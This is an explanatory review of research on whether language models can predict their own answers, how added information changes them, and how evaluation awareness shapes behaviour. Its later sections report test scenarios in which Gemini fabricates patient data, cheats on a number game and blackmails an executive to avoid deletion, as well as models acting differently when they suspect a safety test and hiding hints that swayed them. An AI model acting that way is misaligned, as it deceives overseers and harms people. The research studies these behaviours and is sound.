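Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 109 billion parameters, and four reasoning models.

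As a baseline, they scored each model's single most likely answer as if it were a summary. They then had each model summarise all possible answers, either directly or after reasoning in writing. In the last version, the model first saw 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The table shows the scores of five of the models, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Single answer | Unaided summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
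|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Unaided summaries were generally no better than the single answer, and for most of the larger models they were worse. A few models, mostly small ones, gained a point or two.

The single answer is a strong baseline because it is the ideal summary whenever a model always answers the same way, as Llama 3.3 70B did on 63% of questions. This only partly explains the result. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three question sets, Phi 4 gave varying answers to 97% of questions, yet its unaided summaries scored 99, the same as its single answers. Reasoning improved the score only to 97, while giving the model 20 samples improved it to 87.

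The four reasoning models did no better. The researchers couldn't switch off the reasoning in two of them, QwQ 32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, so they sampled the answers from Qwen2.5 32B instead. Because those two models were summarising a closely related model's answers rather than their own, their results are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

To see what was going wrong, the researchers compared Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers with the summaries it wrote after reasoning. The summaries mentioned several options for 67% of the questions on which the samples agreed and 85% of those on which they differed (calculated from the paper's figures). The summaries therefore gave a little information about whether the answers varied, but on SimpleQA they gave none.

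Some summaries described answers the model didn't give. Asked which A-road passes through Preston and Harrogate, the model named the A65 in seven of the ten samples shown and the A59 in three, but its summary claimed that no single road passes through both. For the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, the answer was 1988 in all ten samples, but the summary added that it could have been 1986.

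### What the samples supply

The models could write a faithful summary when given samples of their answers. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its samples scored 88, and summaries written by people scored 90. So the models' difficulty without samples was in finding out what their answers would be, not in describing a distribution in prose.

However, a good summary of samples is not evidence of privileged access, because another model could summarise the same ten answers, as Gemini did for the validation study.

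The evidence against unaided self-knowledge has a gap, though, because the prompts asked for "all possible answers to this question", not for the answers the model itself would give. A model that mentions 1986 may be describing what the historical record leaves open, which is a reasonable way to read the request. A fairer test would ask the model how often it would give each answer and compare those figures with its samples.

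The fine-tuning experiment partly fills this gap. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of its sampled answers, so the training target was the model's own distribution regardless of how the prompt was worded. After 20 passes through summaries from one question set, the model's score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87. On new questions from the same set it improved only from 94 to 93, and on a different set it worsened from 95 to 98. The researchers suspect that the model memorised individual summaries. The experiment tested only one small model, and Blandfort and Pawar successfully trained Llama-3.3-70B to forecast its rate of "yes" answers on new groups of questions. But forecasting a single rate for a familiar kind of question is much easier than listing the answers it might give to an unfamiliar one.

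### Distributions over facts and other people

Many of the probability lists that language models write can be mistaken for forecasts of their own answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), for example, prompts a model for fewer than five possible answers, with confidence scores that add up to 1. The scores estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, not how often the model will give it. A model might answer Paris in every sample and still assign it 70% confidence. That figure may be well calibrated as confidence in the answer, but it is 30 points too low as a forecast of what the model will answer.

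Other studies test whether models can state the distribution of answers in a human population. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways for a model to express a group's opinions: its token probabilities, a sequence of sampled choices, and percentages written as text. They found that models may describe a distribution correctly without being able to sample from it, and call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same pattern in most general-purpose models across nine tasks. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled than when describing the distribution. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second when the researchers sampled its answers and last when it wrote out the distribution.

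A model that describes people better than it imitates them must be describing its own answers inaccurately. Suppose people split 60/40 on a question, and the model writes 60/40 but chooses the first option in 95% of samples. Its statement is exactly right about people and 35 points off about itself. More generally, for any distance d that obeys the triangle inequality, as the Wasserstein distance does,

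d(stated, sampled) ≥ d(sampled, human) − d(stated, human)

The amount by which the written distribution beats the samples is therefore the least by which it can be wrong as a self-report.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) overlook this distinction in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compare models with respondents to the World Values Survey, and treat the percentages a model writes for each option as the model's own opinion distribution. They chose this method because Meister and colleagues had found that it outperformed the alternatives, but that comparison measured how well each method matched human groups. GPT-5 came closest to the surveyed countries on average, scoring 0.86 out of 1, but this may only mean that it writes plausible survey results. A user who repeatedly asked it one of the survey questions could still get nearly the same answer every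 time.

### When stated, token-level and sampled probabilities diverge

Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique from Zhang and colleagues (2025), makes use of such a difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that human raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences pushes models towards a few typical answers. With Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than a single joke, and then draws one according to those probabilities. A joke listed with a probability of 0.35 might come up far more often when the user asks for only one. The technique is useful because the list is more varied than the model's ordinary answers, but for the same reason the list describes those answers poorly.

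The variety may not depend on asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers after a plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of that difference came from the prompt's format, since a plain request in the same format as the Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 76%. A varied list is also no evidence that the probabilities listed with the answers match the model's behaviour.

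Token probabilities and sampled frequencies can diverge too. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a target distribution and asked each for a list of several hundred numbers that followed it. They compared the target with the finished list and with the token probabilities at each step. In what they call D-models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, one number had a probability close to 1 at nearly every step, but that number kept changing. In E-models, including Mistral Small and GPT-4o, the probabilities at each step were more spread out and closer to the target.

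The D-models and E-models differed much less in their finished lists than in the steps that produced them. In one task, the target gave the number 4 a probability of 0.2 and the other eight digits 0.1 each. Converted to total variation distance, the average gap between the token probabilities and the target at each step was 0.78 for the D-models and 0.43 for the E-models. The gap between the finished lists and the target was only 0.11 for the D-models and 0.14 for the E-models. A reader who saw only a D-model's probabilities at one step would conclude that it always gives the same number, even though the numbers in its list are fairly evenly spread.

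How D-models manage this is unclear. Gu and colleagues tested whether a number's probability rises when it has appeared too rarely in the list so far, but found correlations below 0.1. They suggest that the model follows an overall plan, but they don't identify one. Their test only measured changes from one step to the next, so it could have missed a slower correction.

GPT-4o counts as an E-model because its probabilities were relatively spread out while it wrote a list. But when Jang and colleagues asked it for a single choice at a 70/30 rate, it always gave the same option. A model's statement of how often it would give each answer could therefore be accurate for a list and wrong for a single choice.

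## Whether a model knows how new information would change its answer

Even if a model could state its answer distribution perfectly, it would be describing its answers to only one prompt. To find out what the answer depends on, an experimenter has to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, and the model can try to predict the result.

The experimenter records the model's answer, then asks what the model would answer if some information were added, removed or altered. The experimenter then makes that change in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer or its prediction, and compares the prediction with the new answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, uses the question "If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change?" The correct reply either gives the new answer or states that the answer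 would stay the same.

Suppose an experimenter runs this test on 100 questions, adding one sentence to each. The numbers are invented:

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a change | 9 (correct) | 3 (false alarm) |
| Model predicted no change | 31 (missed change) | 57 (correct) |

The missed changes reveal a hidden condition if the answers don't mention the added sentence. The sentence changed the answer, but the model left it out when describing what its answer depends on. In a false alarm, the model names a condition that made no difference.

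The model predicted that its answer would change on 12 of the 100 questions, and its answer changed on 40. Its predictions were right on 66 questions, but always predicting "no change" would have been right on 60. Nine of the 12 changes it predicted happened, a precision of 75%, but it predicted only 9 of the 40 actual changes, a recall of about 23%.

An answer can also change by chance, because two samples from the same prompt may differ. So experimenters either use the model's top choice at temperature 0 or compare answer rates over many samples before and after the edit, as *Would this change your answer?* does.

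### An early result on documents and hints

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied how new information affects a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer. The researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly (IK stands for "I know"). The estimate came from an extra output attached to the network, not from text the model wrote. The researchers trained this output on how often the model's sampled answers were right.

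The largest model's P(IK), its estimated probability of answering correctly, was 18% when it was asked which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78%, although the training had used only questions without documents. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across a set of trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more. On school maths problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model but produced lower estimates than good hints, and hints from a different problem lowered the estimate.

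P(IK) is a forecast of whether a model will be right, not of which answer it will give. If a document makes a model switch from one wrong answer to another, the model's chance of being right stays at zero. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with another example, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random from that range will be right about 75% of the time, but you can't tell from that figure which number it will pick.

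The model also had the article in its context when it gave the higher estimate, and the researchers didn't ask it beforehand how much an article would help. A student may recognise that a textbook page makes a question easy, even if they couldn't have predicted this before opening the book.

The estimate could also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. The model that answered correctly had an average P(IK) of 0.46 or 0.48, depending on the model, and the other averaged 0.41. Only a small part of the estimate was therefore specific to the model.

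### The smallest edit that would flip a decision

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the edit. One task described a house by its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked whether it cost more than $1.5 million. They collected the model's decisions for all 1,600 combinations of these features. They then showed the model a house with the decision it had made and asked it to change the description so that it would have made the opposite decision. Two similar tasks concerned income and heart disease.

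An edit is valid if the model really does reverse its decision when it sees the edited house in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. The researchers measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which for numerical features is the average change as a fraction of each feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ_k |z_k − z′_k| / R_k

Here z and z′ are the original and edited houses, p is the number of features, and R_k is the range of feature k. If the number of bedrooms runs from one to five, adding one is a change of a quarter of the range, so with four features the distance is 0.25/4, or about 0.06. The excess distance is how much further the model's edit goes than the smallest edit that would have worked.

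When the seven models were asked only for an edit that would reverse their decision, their edits were nearly always valid but much too large. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity, but its excess distance on houses was 0.42. When it had to make a house expensive enough to reverse its decision, it chose the largest house in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. It was right that such a house would change its decision, but that reveals little about where its threshold lies.

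When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually made edits too small to change their answers. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were much closer to minimal than before, but the models found the smallest edit only 15% of the time on average. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues checked whether something other than poor self-prediction could explain the failures. They ruled out unstable decisions because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with the distance measure may have contributed to some models' failures, since Llama identified the closest of four houses only 72% of the time. But o3 identified it every time and still failed the main task.

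The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from the house-price task by DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model based on Llama. The model never explicitly tried to predict its own decision in these traces, and it often referred to the threshold as if it belonged to another model that it couldn't examine. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan for proposing an edit, predicting its own decision, and adjusting the edit accordingly. The model started predicting its decisions, but it was often wrong. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

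So a failure to attempt self-prediction can't be the whole problem. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, models that were trained to do this became much better at judging the effects of edits.

### Predicting the effect of a missing picture

In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the model has access to the exact edit. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can predict the effect of information they don't have. The ten models they tested included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

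In one task, a model lists a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The researchers first withhold one input, such as the poster. In a single response, the model lists the genres, predicts the list it would give if it also had the poster, and judges whether the summary is sufficient to settle the question. In a separate run, the model receives both inputs. The predicted change is the share of cases in which the model's forecast differs from its answer from one input. The executed change is the share in which its answer from both inputs differs from its answer from one.

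The table gives the medians for each task over the ten models and both choices of which input to withhold.

| Task | The two inputs | Predicted change | Executed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function | Formula, graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | Table of connections, drawing | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

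Restoring a withheld input changed answers more than the models predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input. In the other two, it changed no answers. Enabling written reasoning in two of the smaller models left the overall gap between predicted and actual change almost the same.

In the function and network tasks, both inputs contain the same information, but the models read text much better than pictures. On the network task, their accuracy was typically about 32 points higher with the table alone than with the drawing alone. To predict how adding the table would change its answer, a model given only the drawing would have to know that it reads drawings badly. Otherwise, it seems reasonable to predict that a second input with the same information will change nothing.

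The film figures are harder to interpret. A single added or dropped genre counts as a change, although a looser rule that requires only 75% overlap between lists still gives 62.9%. A larger problem is that the lists also change with the prompt. The current answer and the answer with both inputs came from different prompts, because only the first prompt asked for a self-report. Among the eight models with downloadable weights, switching between these prompts changed the genre list in about 60% of cases even when the inputs stayed the same.

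When Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison, restoring the missing input still changed 61% or 71% of the lists, depending on the prompt, so the gap isn't just caused by mixing prompts. But rewording the prompt changes the lists about as often as a new input does. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the restored information from the model's general sensitivity to a different prompt.

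Asking for a specific new answer may also understate the models' awareness of their sensitivity. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to the poster changing its list, but no more than a 5% chance to any particular new list. Its best guess is still the current list, which has a 30% chance. If it gives that guess every time, its predicted rate of change is 0%, even though it put the chance of a change at 70%.

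The question about sufficiency avoids this problem, because the model can call its information insufficient without knowing what the poster shows. But on films, the models typically called it insufficient for only 11.6% of inputs, and these claims covered 13.9% of the answers that changed. The precision of the claims, meaning the share for which the answer did change, was 77.6%, not much above the 70.1% expected from random claims. On the driving questions, the claims covered 58.6% of the changes and their median precision was 100%, but there were only 55 questions.

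Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered with only one of them. The models had seen both inputs, so unknown content can't explain their errors. According to totals calculated from the paper's categories, the models claimed that the plot summary alone would give the same genres in 77% of cases, but it did so in 45%. For the poster alone, the claimed and actual rates were both about 37%. The models therefore underestimated the poster's contribution but not, at least on average, the plot's.

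### How one sentence tripled the predicted change

The prompt in the main experiment may have encouraged the models to predict no change, whatever effect they expected the poster to have. It told them to repeat their genres if the poster would not change them, and described this as the expected answer whenever the poster would add nothing.

The researchers tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The first only removed that sentence. The second reworded and reordered the self-report, and the third described changing and repeating the answer as equally expected. The fourth kept the sentence but listed "insufficient" before "sufficient". Across the 64 combinations of two models, four tasks, two choices of withheld input and four wordings, executed change exceeded predicted change in 52, equalled it in 8 and fell below it in 4.

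Removing the sentence raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. The researchers compared every wording with the same executed change, 68.8%, so the gap shrank by more than a third, from about 58 points to 37. The median covers only four combinations, which ranged from 16.5% to 68.2% under the new wording. On the function and network tasks, the median predicted change stayed at zero under every wording.

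The experiment supports the finding that these models usually predict too little change, but the size of the shortfall depends partly on what the prompt presents as normal. Using the film forecasts to estimate how sensitive the models believed themselves to be gives a figure under the original wording that is about a third of the figure under the new wording.

### Cues that models don't mention

Experimenters can also reveal hidden conditions by planting hints and checking whether the model mentions them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information about how the answer would be graded. When a hint changed the answer, he checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for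 DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%). Earlier studies found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A user who sees only the final answer may learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 of these cases and finds that they diverge in 55.4%, typically because only the reasoning mentions the hint. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had acknowledged hints most often in its reasoning. In such cases, the hint was hidden from the user but not from a developer who could read the reasoning.

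The second study counts a model as influenced whenever it gives the wrong answer that the hint suggested, even though some models would have given that answer without the hint. A model can also fail to mention a cue without predicting that the cue had no effect. For example, it might leave a professor's opinion out of its explanation but answer correctly if asked whether removing the opinion would change its answer.

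However, the untrained models in *Would this change your answer?* did badly on that question. The small model almost always predicted a change, and the large model almost never predicted one.

### Whether models predict too little change

Some of these experiments can't show whether models more often claim influences that don't exist or miss ones that do. In Mayne and colleagues' task, every edit comes with a claim that the decision will flip, so an invalid edit is always a false alarm. The studies of unmentioned cues select cases in which the cue appears to have changed the answer, so they can find only missed influences. Both kinds of error exist, but comparing how often they occur requires a test in which the model can make either one.

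In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and measured the log odds of a yes. They then asked each model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, and compared this with its answer when the prompt left out those details.

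Removing race and gender changed GPT-4.1's log odds by 3.85 on average. Its predictions of these blinded answers were off by 9.24 on average, so repeating its original answers would have been more accurate. The predictions must have differed from the original answers by at least 9.24 − 3.85 = 5.39 on average, more than the actual change. Qwen's predictions moved by at least 4.12 while its answers moved by 1.34, so both models predicted too much change. Many of these shifts may not have affected the decision, since going from log odds of 5 to 9 only raises the probability of a yes from 99.3% to 99.99%. The instruction also made the models more likely to answer yes, so part of the shift may be a reaction to its wording rather than a forecast.

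The same two models made the opposite error when they judged disputes between a user and another person. Christian and Mazor showed them both accounts and swapped which one belonged to the user. By default, the swap changed Qwen's log odds by 16.1. The researchers also told the models to imagine not knowing which account was the user's. A model that could do this would support each account equally strongly before and after the swap, but the swap still changed Qwen's log odds by more than 11. GPT-4.1's preference for the user also shrank under this instruction but didn't disappear.

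Language models can also predict too little change when they forecast another model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had language models predict another model's answers to altered questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was changed to ask about a sports car. They found that a common failure was to reuse the model's answer to the original question. A model that predicts no change in its own answer may be taking the same shortcut.

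Models more often predict too little change than too much when they can simply repeat their current answer, as in the withheld-input study. But the direction of the error varies between models and, for the same model, between tasks, so a developer can't correct the forecasts by assuming that the real change will always be larger.

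## How a model's guess about its situation shapes its answers

A model's answer can depend on what it assumes about things the prompt leaves open. To say how old a politician is, for instance, it has to assume today's date. It may also make assumptions about who is asking, whether the conversation is a test, and what kind of system it is. An experimenter can delete a hint from a prompt or supply a missing poster and compare the answers, but these hidden conditions are harder to vary.

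Most of the research concerns evaluation awareness. Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model would mislead them if it behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

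### One refusal rate for several situations

If a self-prediction doesn't specify what situation the model assumes it is in, it averages over the situations the model might assume. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) give real figures for such an average in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because the model often mentioned a test when answering them. GPT-5-mini then sorted the responses by the kind of test the reasoning mentioned. In a capability test, the user wants to see what the model can do, such as follow complicated instructions, and in a safety test, whether it will refuse.

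| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 35% |
| Capability test | 11% | 43% |
| Safety test | 11% | 80% |
| Both | 7% | 54% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4% | 77% |

The average refusal rate, weighted by these shares, is about 44%. If Qwen had forecast 44%, it would have been right overall, but 9 points too high for the responses that mention no test and 36 points too low for those that mention a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri measured only the behaviour. To find out whether Qwen can predict this difference, an experimenter would have to ask it for separate forecasts, such as how often it would refuse if it took the request for a safety test.

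The model complied in 57% of the responses that mentioned a capability test and 25% of those that mentioned a safety test. Part of this gap may arise because some requests look more like safety tests and are also easier to refuse, but a large gap remained when the researchers compared responses prompt by prompt. Even then, suspecting a safety test may not have caused the refusals, because a model already heading towards a refusal may mention a safety test as part of its justification.

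### What Gemini took the scenario to be

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro, using three simulated environments. One contains 40 workplace tasks in which the model can succeed by doing something unethical, such as inventing missing patient data before an audit. In another, the model has 15 attempts to guess a secret number from unreliable feedback, but it can also open the file containing the answer. In the third, it plays an office assistant that can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive about an affair.

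A second Gemini model read the complete reasoning and rated from 0 to 5 how clearly Gemini treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as. In runs rated 2 or more, which counted as clear awareness, Gemini acted unethically almost as often on average as it did overall, so a researcher who only checked whether it had noticed something artificial would have found little difference.

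The differences appeared when the judge sorted the runs by the situation Gemini thought it was in. Gemini avoided unethical actions when it suspected a trap, such as an attempt to trick it into breaking safety rules, and took fewer than usual when it suspected a safety evaluation. It took more unethical actions than usual when it thought it faced a puzzle or capability challenge, or a simulation in which it should play along. In the blackmail scenario, Gemini reasoned that the strict deadline and the unreachable chief executive were parts of a puzzle whose solution was blackmail. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models also tended to play along when they recognised a scenario as fictional, adopting the role of a misaligned AI.

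The essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* estimates from DeepMind's chart that Gemini still behaved badly in about 25% of the runs where it suspected a safety evaluation. In one run, Gemini called the task "a classic AI ethics test" but still manipulated the data, describing the task as an incredibly clever puzzle. The essay suggests that the model continues a scenario in whatever way fits it best, so a story obviously about blackmail would lead it to write blackmail. That would explain some of these cases, but DeepMind's team considers the mixed reasoning unexplained.

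The team also states that it has no direct causal evidence. The sorting method is another reason for caution, because when Gemini considered more than one possible situation, the judge had to choose the one it had effectively acted on. If Gemini considered both a safety test and a puzzle and then cheated, the judge would probably have chosen the puzzle, so the sorting itself creates some of the association between puzzles and unethical actions.

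The environments may also contribute to the difference between situations. The prompt for the number game describes the task as a measure of algorithmic reasoning, which encourages Gemini to see it as a puzzle, and the game makes cheating easy. If many of the puzzle runs came from this game, part of the difference between situations is due to the difference between tasks. However, one instruction probably made the difference smaller. The judge of ethical behaviour had to take Gemini's interpretation of the task into account if it was plausible, which would have excused some of the actions Gemini took when it thought it was playing a game.

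Gemini might also decide to cheat first and call the scenario a puzzle afterwards. DeepMind's team doubts this because evaluators judge what a model does, so the excuse wouldn't help it pass. That is a good argument against a deliberate excuse, but a model could have learned to rationalise its choices without trying to persuade anyone.

### Changing the assumption

To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri edited the model's reasoning. For each of 52 requests, they took a response whose reasoning didn't mention a test and replaced one sentence with one about a particular kind of test. The model then completed the response 50 times. For comparison, they also inserted the neutral sentence "The user is testing me."

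Ten of the eleven sentences inserted into the model's reasoning shifted compliance in the predicted direction. In the main contrast, compliance differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these effects. The results section reports that the safety sentences increased compliance and most of the capability sentences reduced it, but the discussion reports fewer refusals after the capability sentences. The discussion matches the pattern in the unedited responses, and the charts of these contrasts show refusal rates, so the results section may describe refusals as compliance. Either way, the kind of test mentioned in the reasoning affected what the model did. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the user was real, because every inserted sentence,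 including the neutral one, mentioned a test.

A model may also mention a test because it already suspected one. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut responses off just before the sentence about a test and let the model continue, it mentioned the same kind of test again in 66% of the continuations. The prompt and the earlier reasoning had apparently pushed it towards that interpretation. An earlier study of another model, Kimi K2.5, instead traced the change in behaviour to the sentence itself, so models may differ.

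Researchers can also change a network's internal activations directly, which is called steering. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a steering experiment in which suppressing activation patterns associated with fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention evaluations less and misbehave more. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because it was suspicious, the opposite of what Gemini's puzzle runs suggest. But those patterns may also help the model notice wrongdoing, and suppressing them could cause misbehaviour for that reason.

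Steering can also change what kind of test a model suspects. Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen towards evaluation awareness. Among responses that mentioned a test, the share that mentioned only a capability test rose from 29% to 57%, while the share that mentioned only a safety test fell from 44% to 19%. Measuring evaluation awareness as a single quantity would have missed this shift.

The simplest method is to tell the model its situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares 35 open models' responses to harmful requests with and without added text that presented the request as, for example, real, hypothetical or graded. On average, the models complied less when the text said that the request was real or that the answer would be graded.

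This result is hard to explain if the added text only changed whether the model believed the request was a test. If a model treats the original request as either real or a test, its original compliance rate is an average of its rates in those two cases, so it can't be higher than both. The original rate could be higher if models sometimes took the request as something else, such as fiction, since hypothetical framing increased compliance in a few models. The added text may also have made models more cautious by drawing attention to consequences or to a grader. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between responses with and without a given framing were statistically significant, so most individual effects were unclear.

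A model's assumption about what kind of system it is could also affect its answers. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* summarises an experiment from *The Artificial Self* in which an AI assistant with a goal had to choose between taking a harmful action and accepting shutdown, which would end its work on the goal. The researchers varied both the goal and how the AI's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, described its identity. According to the essay, changing the identity affected the outcome about as much as changing the goal.

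The essay takes this to mean that changing a model's identity changes its goals, but an identity description can also work as an instruction. For example, telling a model that it is only a tool suggests that it should let people switch it off. The experiment also doesn't show which identity a model assumes when the prompt doesn't give one. The same paper reportedly found that GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or tool, and Claude models generally as an agent with coherent intentions. Those preferences may not match the models' default assumptions, but they suggest which identities to test.

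### A stated probability of being tested

An experimenter can also ask a model directly how likely a particular situation is. In a conversation that a user published in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, gave a probability of 0.35 that the conversation was an evaluation. It started from an estimate that 5–10% of the tool's traffic consists of evaluations. It named the user's question as the strongest evidence of a test, because ordinary users rarely ask it. As evidence against a test, it cited the tool's memory files, which recorded earlier work, such as fixing a laptop's sleep problem, that a tester would have had to invent.

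The user then asked what the probability would be in three other versions of the conversation. The last column is calculated from the model's answers.

| Version of the conversation | Stated probability of an evaluation | Odds compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 | – |
| The user has an Anthropic email address | 0.65 | 3.4 times as high |
| There are no memory files | 0.55 | 2.3 times as high |
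| 20 turns of debugging come first | 0.10 | About one fifth |

These are counterfactual self-predictions about a stated belief. The published conversation contains only the forecasts, not the model's answers in the other versions.

The model's check on its own figures couldn't have failed. Removing the memory files had raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.55, so it calculated their effect as 0.20. It then subtracted 0.20 from 0.55, got 0.35 again, and described the figures as self-consistent. The user had also asked it to consider how often testers use questions like this one, and in the same reply it raised its original estimate to 0.45 but didn't change the other three figures. If the email address, memory files and debugging count for as much as before, those figures should have become about 0.74, 0.65 and 0.14.

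The conversation shows that a model can list features of its situation that would change its estimate, and by how much. Checking whether the estimate is calibrated would take many conversations of known origin. The estimate also can't be applied to an ordinary coding session, because the strongest evidence for a test was a question that most users never ask. The model wrote that it had no reason to behave differently whether or not it was being tested, but the conversation contains no task whose result could depend on that belief, so the claim is untested.

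### Do stated probabilities follow the evidence or the wording?

One objection is that such numbers depend mainly on how the user asks for them. Jhang (2026) studied this in *Hearsay or Fact?*, using everyday scenes instead of questions about the model itself. For instance, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly once you learn of a water-splashing festival nearby.

Jhang used up to 240 scenes, each with a statement that might be true of it. One additional sentence made the statement more likely and another made it less likely. In separate conversations, models gave a probability without any additional sentence (p₀), with the strengthening sentence (p_S), and with the weakening sentence (p_W). Jhang averaged the movements in the expected directions:

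s = ½[(p_S − p₀) + (p₀ − p_W)] = ½(p_S − p_W)

If the probability is 80% after the strengthening sentence and 40% after the weakening one, s is 20 points, whatever the starting probability was. In all 15 configurations (each a model with particular settings), the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points.

Jhang then introduced the same sentences with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less on average in 13 configurations, with no clear reduction in the other two. Smaller movements may be reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. But in many of the configurations, the new wording also made probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, which simply giving the evidence less weight doesn't explain.

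The format of the question changed the answers even when the evidence was the same. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single probability and took their weighted average. The share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In some configurations, the average movement in response to evidence also shrank, by as much as 13.7 points.

The models' stated probabilities responded more strongly to evidence than to the change from fact to hearsay, but the exact values depended partly on how Jhang asked for them. If the same is true when models estimate their own situation, the order of Claude's four estimates is more trustworthy than the figure of 0.35. Even the order needs checking, because Claude gave the other three estimates in a conversation that already contained the 0.35, whereas Jhang used a separate conversation for each probability.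 Jhang also had no correct probabilities for the scenes, so the study can't show whether the models changed their probabilities too much or too little.

### Measuring the effect of an assumption

Asking a model whether it is being tested can make it suspect that it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's reply doesn't show whether it recognised an evaluation while answering the original prompt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore counts spontaneous mentions of a test separately from answers to later questions. In a discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one participant argues that asking a model which of two transcripts is an evaluation gives only an upper limit on its awareness, since the question reveals that one of them is.

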